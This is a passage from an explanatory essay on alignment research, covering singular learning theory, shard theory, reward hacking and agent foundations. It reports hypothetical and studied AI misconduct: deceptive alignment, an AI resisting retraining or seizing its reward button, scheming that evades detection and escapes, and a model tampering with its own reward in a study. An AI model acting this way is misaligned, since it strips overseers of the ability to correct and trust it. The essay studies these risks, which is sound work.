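B is more probable than A until n/log n reaches the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss, which is 30/0.002, or 15,000. This happens at about 180,000 data points. The change is sudden because a difference in free energy is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. At 170,000 data points B is almost two billion times as probable as A, and at 190,000 A is almost five million times as probable as B. Murfet regards such jumps between kinds of solution, called phase transitions, as the theory's main lesson.

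The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that may depend on where training starts. Murfet thinks this constant is large enough to matter in experiments. A constant of 100 in B's favour would delay the switch until about 236,000 data points.

### Measuring λ in a trained network

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed letting the weights wander. Their algorithm starts from the trained weights and repeats a small step that lowers the loss, adding random noise and a pull back towards the starting point each time. The more directions in which the loss rises steeply, the higher it is on average during the walk. The estimate is

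λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If nβ is 1,000 and the loss averages 0.060 during the walk, compared with 0.010 at the start, the estimate is 50. The multiplication works because each direction in which the loss rises like w² adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average, and so contributes one half to λ.

### Stages of learning

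Hoogland, Wang and co-authors used this estimate in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) to follow small language models, with about three million parameters, through training. Training fell into four or five stages. For example, the models learned which word tends to follow another, and later learned to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the text. The estimate showed the boundaries between stages even when the loss curve didn't reveal them. Murfet said that, without the other results, finding stages in the small bumps of the loss curve would have felt like "tea leaf reading".

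Timaeus reports that a variant of λ for individual parts of a network showed attention heads, which move information between words, developing different functions. Some came to match brackets, and some specialised in computer code.

Carroll and co-authors tested the trade-off itself by training transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. A network could learn a general method or memorise the problems in its training set. Memorising was more accurate on those problems but had a higher λ. With an intermediate number of training problems, networks learned the general method first and switched to memorising later, in the order the formula predicts. With many problems, memorising became so complex that the networks never switched.

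This supports the theory better than the existence of stages does, because other theories also predict that learning goes from simple to complex. For example, researchers have shown that networks without the cut-off at zero learn the strongest patterns in their data first.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to training by reward. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the best possible reward, and proved that λ plays the same role. They then trained an agent to find cheese in a grid, where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally went straight to the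 cheese wherever it was. Regret dropped sharply at each change while the estimate of λ rose. An agent whose training stopped at the middle stage would have found the cheese in many episodes while pursuing something simpler than its designers intended.

### The case for alignment

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that the same trade-off could produce misaligned AI even from perfect training data. Developers align today's models largely by choosing what to train them on, such as example answers and people's preferences between answers. Suppose aligned behaviour fits the data better than anything else. It is still likely to be complex, because human values are full of exceptions, so it corresponds to solution A. Solution B is a shortcut that fits the data almost everywhere. With fewer than 180,000 data points, a Bayesian learner would prefer the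 shortcut.

More data eventually solves the problem in this example, but by the same formula it may not prevent deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model that behaves perfectly in training has the same loss as an aligned one, so Bayesian learning favours whichever has the lower λ, and more of the same data doesn't change that. The same is true of the direct translator and the human simulator in ARC's vault example, since both answer every training question correctly. If the human simulator had the lower λ, Bayesian learning would favour it however many questions people labelled.

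Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry that some patterns run so deep in real-world data that a model will learn them more firmly than anything developers add later. An AI might learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and start to sideline them without openly disobeying. The researchers point out that further training can easily undo current safety training, which suggests that current methods change models only superficially.

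Proponents of singular learning theory answer the objection that trial and error has been enough so far by pointing to the steam engine. Engineers built early engines by tinkering, but as steam pressures rose, accidents led to government investigations, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison shows that theory can become necessary, but not that singular learning theory is the right one or that it will be ready in time.

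### Choosing the data

Using the theory for alignment requires knowing how a change in the training data would change the model. In 2025 Baker and co-authors introduced a measure of this for small language models, which they called susceptibility. For a single training example it is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test, ℓ is the loss on the example and L is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over the same kind of random walk that gives λ. Suppose that whenever the wandering weights do unusually well on a certain example, they also do well on a test of honesty. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, so giving that example more weight in training should lower the loss on the honesty test. Researchers can estimate this for every example without retraining the network.

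*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups pieces of text by how a model's components respond to them. It reports that groups from a model with 14 million parameters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the small model.

In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet then reversed the calculation. They started with a desired change in the model and worked out how to reweight the data to produce it. In a small language model, they could speed up or delay the development of the circuit that continues repeated sequences. On an artificial bracket-balancing task, they could choose which of two algorithms a network learned.

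The largest test so far concerns a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model on the scores. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data of a nine-billion-parameter model to reduce this bias, and trained it again. They tested it on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers, and checked the result on a second benchmark.

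| Test | Accuracy with original data | Accuracy with reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gap between questions where style helped and questions where it hurt fell from 45 percentage points to 17, so the model relied less on style, but it did not become more accurate overall. A method that does not use singular learning theory has produced a similar gain on the hardest questions, though for a different model. The experiment shows that the technique works on a model of practical size, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

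As a side effect, the method made the reward model much worse at judging answers to safety questions that a model ought to answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them. When they set separate targets for each subject, overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3. An average-case program can accept such results and keep improving. Under a worst-case standard, an unforeseen loss of judgement on safety questions would count against the method even though the researchers found its cause.

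### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the space of weights and need not reach the solution that a Bayesian learner considers most probable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls singular learning theory exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for gradient descent. *Patterning* relies on the assumption that gradient descent finds solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Murfet told AXRP that nobody had rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent.

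The reply is empirical. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that a network after a certain number of training steps behaves like a Bayesian learner with a certain amount of data, with more steps corresponding to more data. The regression experiment fits this, because gradient descent reached the simpler solution first and then moved to the more accurate one, and the cheese experiment fits it too. But both used small networks on artificial tasks, and neither shows how many training steps correspond to how many data points. The formula can therefore suggest the order in which solutions appear, but not when a real network will stop using a shortcut during training. A worst-case critic could also describe a network that gradient descent reaches but a Bayesian learner would not, and the theory doesn't rule it out.

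### Can researchers trust the estimates?

The random walk's estimates can be unreliable for several reasons. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that the estimates are good for ranking solutions, but exact values are hard to get. If the steps are too large, the walk can move from one solution to another. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that the walk has no theoretical guarantee of converging, and that tuning its settings can be burdensome. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings that suited one network gave an unreliable estimate for another (157 ± 57). Some estimates for a single neuron were negative, which is impossible for the true λ.

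Ranking λ values is enough to find stages in training, but the exact values matter for predicting when a switch will happen. If the gap in λ between A and B were 60 instead of 30, the switch would come at about 386,000 data points, more than twice as late.

Timaeus replies that, as a rule of thumb, anyone with enough compute to train a model can also sample around it. By early 2025 it had made estimates for models with billions of parameters, and it found that a few hundred samples often gave consistent answers even for large models, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

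Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked this on the language model Pythia-1B. They worked out which of its 144 components help it match brackets by switching components off and observing the effect. With standard settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained network. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

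Ji and colleagues then used a different sampling method that kept the model's predictions nearly unchanged. At the end of training, the new estimates ranked the components similarly to switching them off, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. They also found that almost all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The correction for anything more complicated was typically about 0.03% of the total. Statisticians could measure curvature long before anyone applied singular learning theory to language models, so this result seriously challenges the claim that the theory adds something at this scale, though it comes from one model and one artificial task.

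### What standard its researchers aim for

The alignment program built on Watanabe's theorems is prosaic, because its tools need a trained network to sample and a training set to reweight. It would lose most of its purpose if the paradigm changed. The theorems themselves would still hold, since they also cover models that are not neural networks.

Singular learning theory's mathematics is average-case, because the loss in the formula is an average over the training data. If a model fails on one input in a million, and each failure adds 10 to the loss on that input, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. If avoiding the failure raises λ by 30, the formula gives the failing model a higher probability until there are about 53 million data points. If the input that triggers the failure never appears in training, the failing model stays more probable however much data there is. The theory also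 describes which solutions are probable, while a breaker in ARC's 2021 game needs only a plausible one.

The researchers do not claim a guarantee. Murfet said in 2024 that proving things about the outcome of training was "maybe" too ambitious. *SLT for AI Safety* (2025), written for Timaeus, says that progress in the theory may be necessary but "would not be enough to guarantee safety on its own".

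In 2026, Murfet and other Timaeus staff joined researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution. Its chief founder is Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. The organisation was called Sequent when the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered its launch in June. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this first grant is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

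Resolution would ideally build superintelligence alongside a proof that it was safe, but expects to "settle well short of this ideal". It wants a principled reason to believe that good behaviour in situations people control will carry over to situations they do not. It hopes to prove that some training methods make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and certain assumptions about how training works. It adds, "We are not aiming to prove such guarantees for neural networks." The theorems would set a higher standard than good average behaviour, but would still allow a small chance of failure.

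Resolution expects singular learning theory to show when and where to intervene in training, and expects methods such as debate to determine what behaviour to aim for. The theory might also help establish whether training reaches the strategies that the debate theorems assume, a question Buhl and colleagues left open in their safety case for debate. ARC also wants to follow training, but its goal is to explain whatever network results, while Resolution's researchers hope to influence which network results. They do not know of any single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many at once.

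## Where does shard theory fall?

Shard theory is another account of which behaviour a network will acquire when many would fit its training. It starts from how people come to value things, whereas singular learning theory starts from the geometry of the loss. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published it online in September 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, describes their proposal that human values are influences on decisions, built up by past rewards. They call each influence a shard, and each is active only in certain contexts.

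They expected reward training to form shards in AI systems too. Turner then argued that alignment does not require an evaluator that nothing can fool, which conflicts with the worst-case thinking behind ARC's work.

### How rewards build a shard

In CHAI's example, a person's brain releases a reward when they see a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such moments, the person is drawn to spend time with friends.

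A shard can be much simpler than a goal. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner breaks a fondness for candy into small rules, such as grabbing candy when it is in the centre of view, planning to get some when hunger is high and candy is within reach, and salivating when someone says "candy" and hunger is moderate. A real person would have thousands of these rules, and someone who lost the salivation rule would still like candy.

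Turner's worked story for AI concerns a robot that puts away trash. A person presses a button whenever the robot drops something in the bin, and the button delivers a reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, called a policy gradient method, each reward changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, ∇ gives the direction of change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, R is the reward and α sets the step size. Suppose the robot is equally likely to pick up a can or roll past it, and training adjusts one score for each action. If R and α are both 1, a single rewarded pick-up raises the chance of picking up the next can from 50% to 73%. If R is 0, the chance stays at 50%.

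Reward (R) is only a multiplier in this rule, and the network does not receive it as an input. The rule strengthens whatever computation produced the action. While the robot was tidying, that computation probably concerned trash, bins and how to move its arm. After thousands of presses in many rooms, the robot has a collection of influences that steer it towards a tidy room.

Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand what the button does and could press it itself. But past training has strengthened plans that put trash away, and the robot can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a machine that presses buttons and ignores trash. Pressing the button is therefore a bad plan, judged by the robot's present influences. If the robot had hit the button by accident early in training, the reward would have strengthened button-pressing, so Turner advises keeping the button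 out of reach until the robot can predict the effect.

### Is reward the goal?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) generalises from this story. Turner argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward above everything else, and that developers should not treat a reward function as a description of what they want. In Turner's account, reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network, so developers should ask which habits a given schedule of rewards will produce.

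Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward, and some theorems prove that certain algorithms converge on the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replied that these theorems assume an agent that explores everything. The same reasoning would imply that anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding will eventually cross the world to take it. Real agents don't try every action, because many would destroy them.

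Another argument is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training equally favours pursuing reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

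This reply weakens as training becomes more varied. If a system learns to solve mazes, write sonnets and repair software, its tasks have little in common except that each ends in a reward. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-directed thinking for this reason, and critics have since made this a main objection.

Turner also limited the claim to algorithms that learn directly which actions to take. Some systems instead search ahead for actions with high predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner suspected that the important factor is how much of a system's computation goes into searching while it runs.

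### Turner's case against the perfect evaluator

Turner illustrates his argument about evaluators with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or about working hard itself. If he cares about her ratings and is clever enough, he will look for whatever earns the highest rating, including ways of misleading her. She would then need a rating method that works correctly on every plan he could think of. If he cares about the work itself, misleading her would not help him.

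The problem with ratings gets worse as a search considers more plans. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and an evaluator scores each with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is 1. The top-scoring plan has an average error of about 1.2 if there are five plans and about 4.9 if there are a million. A search for the highest score therefore selects for the evaluator's mistakes, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The AI in ARC's vault example is like the son who cares only about ratings.

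Turner proposed building the other kind of agent. In a training story about an AI that values diamonds, developers start with a pretrained model and reward it for collecting diamonds. The resulting agent plans by thinking of a few changes to its current plan and accepting one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It can also predict where its own thinking will lead. It might consider simulating a hostile superintelligence that would convince it that a worthless plan makes diamonds. But it can predict that doing so would lead to few diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to synthesise them instead.

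On this view, an AI's values need to be good enough in the situations it meets, not right in every conceivable one, and the AI will help keep itself out of other situations. Turner compares such an AI to a considerate man who becomes violent whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If the man knows this about himself, he stays away from the house and tries to get rid of the anger.

Turner presented the diamond story as a template that should work for some foreseeably good design choices. He did not expect events to go exactly that way. He also did not aim for an agent that maximises diamonds above all else, which he thought would be extremely hard to make.

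### Where the argument is weakest

A capable agent compares many plans, and each additional plan is another chance to choose one it has misjudged. Suppose one plan in a million would badly mislead the agent's judgement. If the agent draws plans at random, it has a 0.5% chance of meeting such a plan among 5,000 and a 63% chance among a million. Turner replies that the agent does not draw plans at random, because it steers its thinking away from misleading ones. But it can only steer away from those it recognises, and it must recognise them with the same judgement they would mislead.

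Reflection protects bad values as well as good ones. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* imagined an AI that is supposed to value the moon but counts a piece of paper as one. The AI would refuse to have this corrected because, by its present values, losing the paper means losing a moon. The reasoning that keeps Turner's robot from pressing its own button would also lead a misaligned robot to stop people from retraining it. Pope noted that an AI might seize the button to prevent retraining. An agent that guards its aims against training meets part of the description of deceptive alignment.

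Conflict between values raises a similar problem. Pope and Turner describe active shards as bidding for plans, but the theory does not specify how the bids combine. They expect shards that plan ahead to gain influence over simpler ones, because a planning shard can steer the agent away from situations that would activate its rivals. This is how the considerate man avoids the house where he becomes violent. An AI with a strong drive to finish its tasks could likewise learn to avoid situations that would activate its honesty.

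Turner's argument also concerns only misleading inputs that an agent would have to find for itself. It gives little reason to expect safety against inputs written by other people, such as jailbreak prompts, which the model receives without having searched for them.

The most serious gap comes earlier in the argument. The two schoolchildren behave identically whenever the mother's ratings are accurate, so rewarding good behaviour cannot by itself determine which child she gets. ARC found the same problem with the direct translator and the human simulator. Turner acknowledged that the diamond story has "real open questions", but thought that avoiding the need for a perfect evaluator was still a large gain. He is right that an agent with good values would be easier to live with than one that hunts for flaws in its supervisor. But the difficulty then becomes instilling those values and confirming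 that training has done so.

### The mouse and the cheese

Shard theory predicts that training should produce several influences that apply in different contexts, which researchers can check in a small network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked for these influences in a network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network had about 3.5 million parameters, and during training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

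The team then placed the cheese elsewhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. It was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was close. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for path length, although the network receives the whole maze as input.

Halfway through the network, one layer produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers. The researchers identified 11 grids that seemed to track the cheese's location. They checked this by replacing the numbers in some of these grids with numbers recorded in a different maze. The mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but its behaviour changed considerably if the cheese was in a different place.

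The researchers could also control the mouse without retraining it. Changing one of the 32,768 numbers drew the mouse towards a square they chose, reliably for squares in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. In another test, they measured how the layer's numbers differed with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference while the network ran. The mouse then usually ignored the cheese and went to the top right.

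The experiment is good evidence that one network can contain separate influences on its behaviour, and that researchers can weaken one while leaving another in place. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of shard theory. The team examined an already trained network, so the experiment does not show how individual rewards formed the influences. The network also cannot reflect on its own aims, so the experiment could not test the claim that an agent protects itself from misleading inputs.

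The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about shaping values through reward. The developers correctly rewarded the mouse only for reaching the cheese, but training still produced a pull towards a corner. Elliott's cheese-seeking agent went through a similar stage in the experiment on singular learning theory.

### What critics dispute

No one has precisely defined a shard or given a procedure for listing the shards in a trained network. This makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any behaviour that varies with context could count as support. The maze study found influences in one network that fit the description, but it did not provide a general test.

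Critics also doubt that developers can predict which values a schedule of rewards will produce. Small networks with the same design and training data can reach different solutions from different random starting weights. Random starting conditions also led to different outcomes across runs in Harris and colleagues' suggestible-evaluator experiment. This problem is more pressing if values depend heavily on the path of training, as shard theory claims, because a developer would have to control that path.

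The evidence from people is mixed. *Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that precedes them. It also finds that the theory leaves out top-down influences. Other critics cite studies showing that many traits and attitudes are partly inherited, which seems to leave less for lifetime rewards to explain. Defenders answer that genes could affect how a brain learns without encoding any particular value, much as mathematical ability can be heritable even though nobody is born knowing algebra.

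In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang judged the theory's claims one at a time. This is the sensible approach, because someone can accept that reward is not automatically a network's goal and still doubt that human childhood is a good guide to AI. Lang expected that targeted machine learning experiments and a general theory of learning would eventually provide considerably more of the evidence than they did at the time.

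Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, has made an argument that still applies if Turner is right about reward. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) concerns rewards that depend only on what an AI visibly does, which covers almost all the rewards developers use. After a correction, Christiano's warehouse AI could learn either not to tamper or not to get caught, and Byrnes argues that training favours the second. Some rule-breaking will escape detection and earn a reward, so training reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently but reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" every time. Byrnes thinks a capable agent could easily learn the longer rule, since existing game-playing systems learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

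Developers could set traps, offering the AI fake opportunities to misbehave and penalising it for taking them. Byrnes expects this to teach the AI to recognise traps while still wanting to misbehave. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to leave, and he will walk out if a riot empties the prison and the front gate is open.

Byrnes does not assume that the AI values reward. It might want only to write a good scientific paper, and an escaped copy of itself with money and computing power would help with that. A shard theorist could reply that the outcome depends on why a model behaved well when training rewarded it. If a pretrained model is honest out of habit, reward strengthens the habit. Byrnes accepts that today's language models owe most of their competence to pretraining, and that pretraining brings some good behaviour. But his argument applies to future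 models whose competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, and he expects more of that training to dilute the good behaviour.

He also rejects part of the comparison with people. He thinks human social instincts reward and punish some of a person's thoughts as well as their visible actions. If so, people acquire decent values under a kind of reward that AI developers rarely use.

### From theory to training methods

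Turner has written little shard theory since. He later explained that he had burned out on trying to communicate it, had come to see theoretical progress as less important, and had decided to get results by experiment. He now works on safety at Google DeepMind. Two of the methods he developed with Alex Cloud and others apply the idea of asking what a reward or an example strengthens inside a network.

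The first is gradient routing, from 2024, in which developers choose which part of a network each kind of training data may change. For example, they might send all data about dangerous viruses to one block of weights and later delete the block. The researchers showed that this could remove selected knowledge from small language models. They also used it to separate the parts of a simple agent responsible for different behaviours. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists gradient routing among methods for removing capabilities, and it classes that group's target as the pessimistic case.

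Recontextualization, a method from 2025, changes the context in which training strengthens a behaviour. Developers first ask a model for answers with a prompt that discourages cheating, then train it on those answers as though the prompt had permitted cheating. The researchers reported that this made models less likely to lie to users, flatter them, or write code that passed faulty tests without solving the problem, even though the reward still contained the mistakes that encourage such behaviour. This is close to shard theory in practice, because the same reward has a different effect in a different context.

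Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) places recontextualization among engineering methods that target the average case. It lists assumptions for these methods, including that language models do not seem very dangerous and that a model will find it hard to deceive people on its first attempt. In ARC's 2021 game, a breaker could build a failure story from either assumption.

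### What reward hacking implies

Language models now often earn rewards in ways their developers did not intend, and many readers took this as a refutation of Turner's 2022 essay. In a later assessment, Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. A model may find an unintended solution to a task, for example by writing the expected test answers into its code. Or it may pursue the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that computes its score. Turner's claim concerned only pursuit of the signal, and he thinks almost all the observed cases are unintended solutions.

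His main evidence is Anthropic's study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually led a version of Claude towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000, which supports the claim that such models do not mainly seek to tamper with their rewards. The model would still fail a worst-case standard, since at that rate a million comparable opportunities would produce about 240 cases of tampering.

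The result is less informative about motives. Turner points out that an agent can pursue reward without tampering, and that no one can yet reliably test why a model took an action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely, repeating a phrase from its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that an agent would have no concept of reward early in training, so reward could not strengthen thoughts about reward. That holds for the trash robot, but a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. That text includes stories in which clever AIs seek reward, and the model may imitate them. Turner therefore thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

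Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and a model that has it does not need to work out that reward serves some other purpose. Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a model that pursues its reward signal. He would count himself wrong if someone published a system that, in varied settings, chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, and that also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

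The essay's narrowest claim has held up best, that reward does not become a network's goal by definition and that researchers have to find out what training produced. Turner's distinction between the two kinds of reward hacking may matter less for safety than for the theory. In Christiano's example, a model breaks into an outside company to complete a task and earn its reward. That would be alarming whether the model valued the reward or only the completed task.

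Shard theory is prosaic, since it concerns networks that acquire their behaviour from pretraining and reward, although Turner was at first thinking more of a robot than a language model. Its standard is average-case because of an argument about what values are, not just because averages are easier to measure. Turner needs only a plausible story in which training instils good enough values and the agent then preserves them. The diamond story could meet that standard but fail Christiano's worst-case standard, because training might instead produce an agent that cares about whatever looks like a diamond to the person giving the rewards.

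## What standards do researchers use when they expect a different kind of AI?

Shard theory and ARC's program would lose most of their purpose if developers stopped training large neural networks. Foundational researchers want results that would still hold if that happened. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy have looked for guarantees that cover a whole class of agents or environments. The theorist John Wentworth relies more on a hypothesis about which concepts most minds will learn, so his program is the best candidate for foundational work with an average-case standard.

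### MIRI's theory of agents

For most of the 2010s, MIRI's researchers worked on agent foundations, an attempt to define mathematically what it means for something to hold beliefs, make decisions and pursue a goal. The standard theory of rational choice describes an agent that is separate from the world, knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and never changes. But a real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, have limited computing power and might rewrite itself.

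People and machines with limited computing power are uncertain even about mathematics. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π should presumably give each possible value a 10% chance, but ordinary probability theory requires certainty about the right digit because logic already determines it. In 2016 MIRI researchers described an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to unproved statements. They proved that no betting strategy that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited money from those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. This is a worst-case guarantee over betting strategies, but it applies only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

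Newcomb's problem shows how hard it is to set a standard for good decisions. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects an agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has already acted when the agent chooses, so an agent that considers only what its choice can cause takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while an agent that takes only the closed box gets $1 million. The problem matters for AI because others could predict what an AI program will do by running a copy of it.

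MIRI also studied how an AI could trust a smarter successor that it had designed. The AI could not predict each of the successor's actions, so it would need a general reason to believe that the successor kept its goals. Arb Research lists current work on this problem as worst-case.

MIRI wanted arguments that would apply to any capable agent because nobody knew how developers would build the first one, or what it would turn itself into. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair compares the field to computer science, where a good definition of computation let mathematicians prove things about every computer, whatever it was made of. Altair also thinks Archimedes could not have worked out much of this by thought alone, so finding the right definition takes experience as well as reasoning.

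Ngo's *Defining alignment research* classifies agent foundations as worst-case research. The field's theorems cover every agent that fits their definitions, but they guarantee nothing about an AI that doesn't. This is a weakness if shard theory is right that a trained network is a collection of influences, each active in certain contexts, rather than one coherent agent. MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, though people elsewhere continue to work on agent foundations.

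### Kosoy's rule for an uncertain world

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from a related problem. A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses about its environment and shifts its confidence between them as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees assume that the list includes the truth, but it probably won't, because the world is far more complicated than any agent inside it can describe. Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism, the framework she developed with Alexander Appel, is meant to address this problem.

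An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things open, because it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* traces the idea to the theory of imprecise probability. For example, a delivery robot might assume that each street takes between two and six minutes to cross, without assigning any probabilities within that range. The agent then chooses the policy whose expected payoff is best in the least favourable environment that the hypothesis allows:

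choose π to maximise min over e in H of E[U | π, e]

Here π is a policy, H is the set of environments, U is the payoff and E is its average. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which of two environments it is in.

| Action | Payoff in environment 1 | Payoff in environment 2 | Average at even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

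An agent that assumes even odds picks A. An infra-Bayesian agent picks B if it can rule out neither environment. If the infra-Bayesian agent later learns that environment 1 has at least a 60% chance, A's worst-case average rises to 6, and the agent switches to A.

The agent can also assign probabilities to several hypotheses. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that either environment is possible, and 50% to the hypothesis that it is in environment 1. A's score is then the average of 0 and 10, which is 5, so it again beats B. The rule takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages across hypotheses according to their probabilities.

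The same mathematics can handle Newcomb's problem. The agent allows for either prediction and treats any case in which the predictor is wrong as the best possible outcome. The worst case is therefore a correct prediction, which yields $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works through several such puzzles and states a theorem that connects the agent's best policy to the best policy for the puzzle, if the puzzle meets a technical condition.

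Gelb also shows how an agent can plan with a coarse model, such as the robot's range of crossing times, and still have a performance guarantee in the detailed world. These guarantees are regret bounds, which limit how far a learner falls short of the best policy. Appel and Kosoy published new bounds in the *Proceedings of Thirty Eighth Conference on Learning Theory* (2025), and the following year's *Conference Program* lists a paper by Kosoy on learning from ambiguous predictions.

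This framework relaxes the requirement that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, but the real environment must still fall within one of the sets. Broader sets make that easier to satisfy, but if a set allows every conceivable environment, the worst case is equally terrible for every action and the rule gives no guidance. Environments with irreversible mistakes, such as the two doors of which one is deadly, are also still a problem.

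A regret bound also doesn't specify whose payoff the agent is maximising. Kosoy calls alignment "fundamentally a two-body problem" because people are confused about their own preferences, and she wants one theory of agents that covers both people and AIs. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes a hypothetical protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, under which an AI would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. The AI would first have to identify its user within a description of the physical world. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses the theory behind this step.

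Kosoy uses a standard that is worst-case over environments, which she would call "robust". Her agenda is foundational because its theorems do not depend on neural networks, although she does not rule out that someone will develop a good theory of deep learning. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that the agenda had the equivalent of three full-time researchers.

### Will AIs share human concepts?

Kosoy's agent can work with any set of hypotheses, while Wentworth expects the world to limit which concepts are useful. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes the natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many different kinds of minds will arrive at them.

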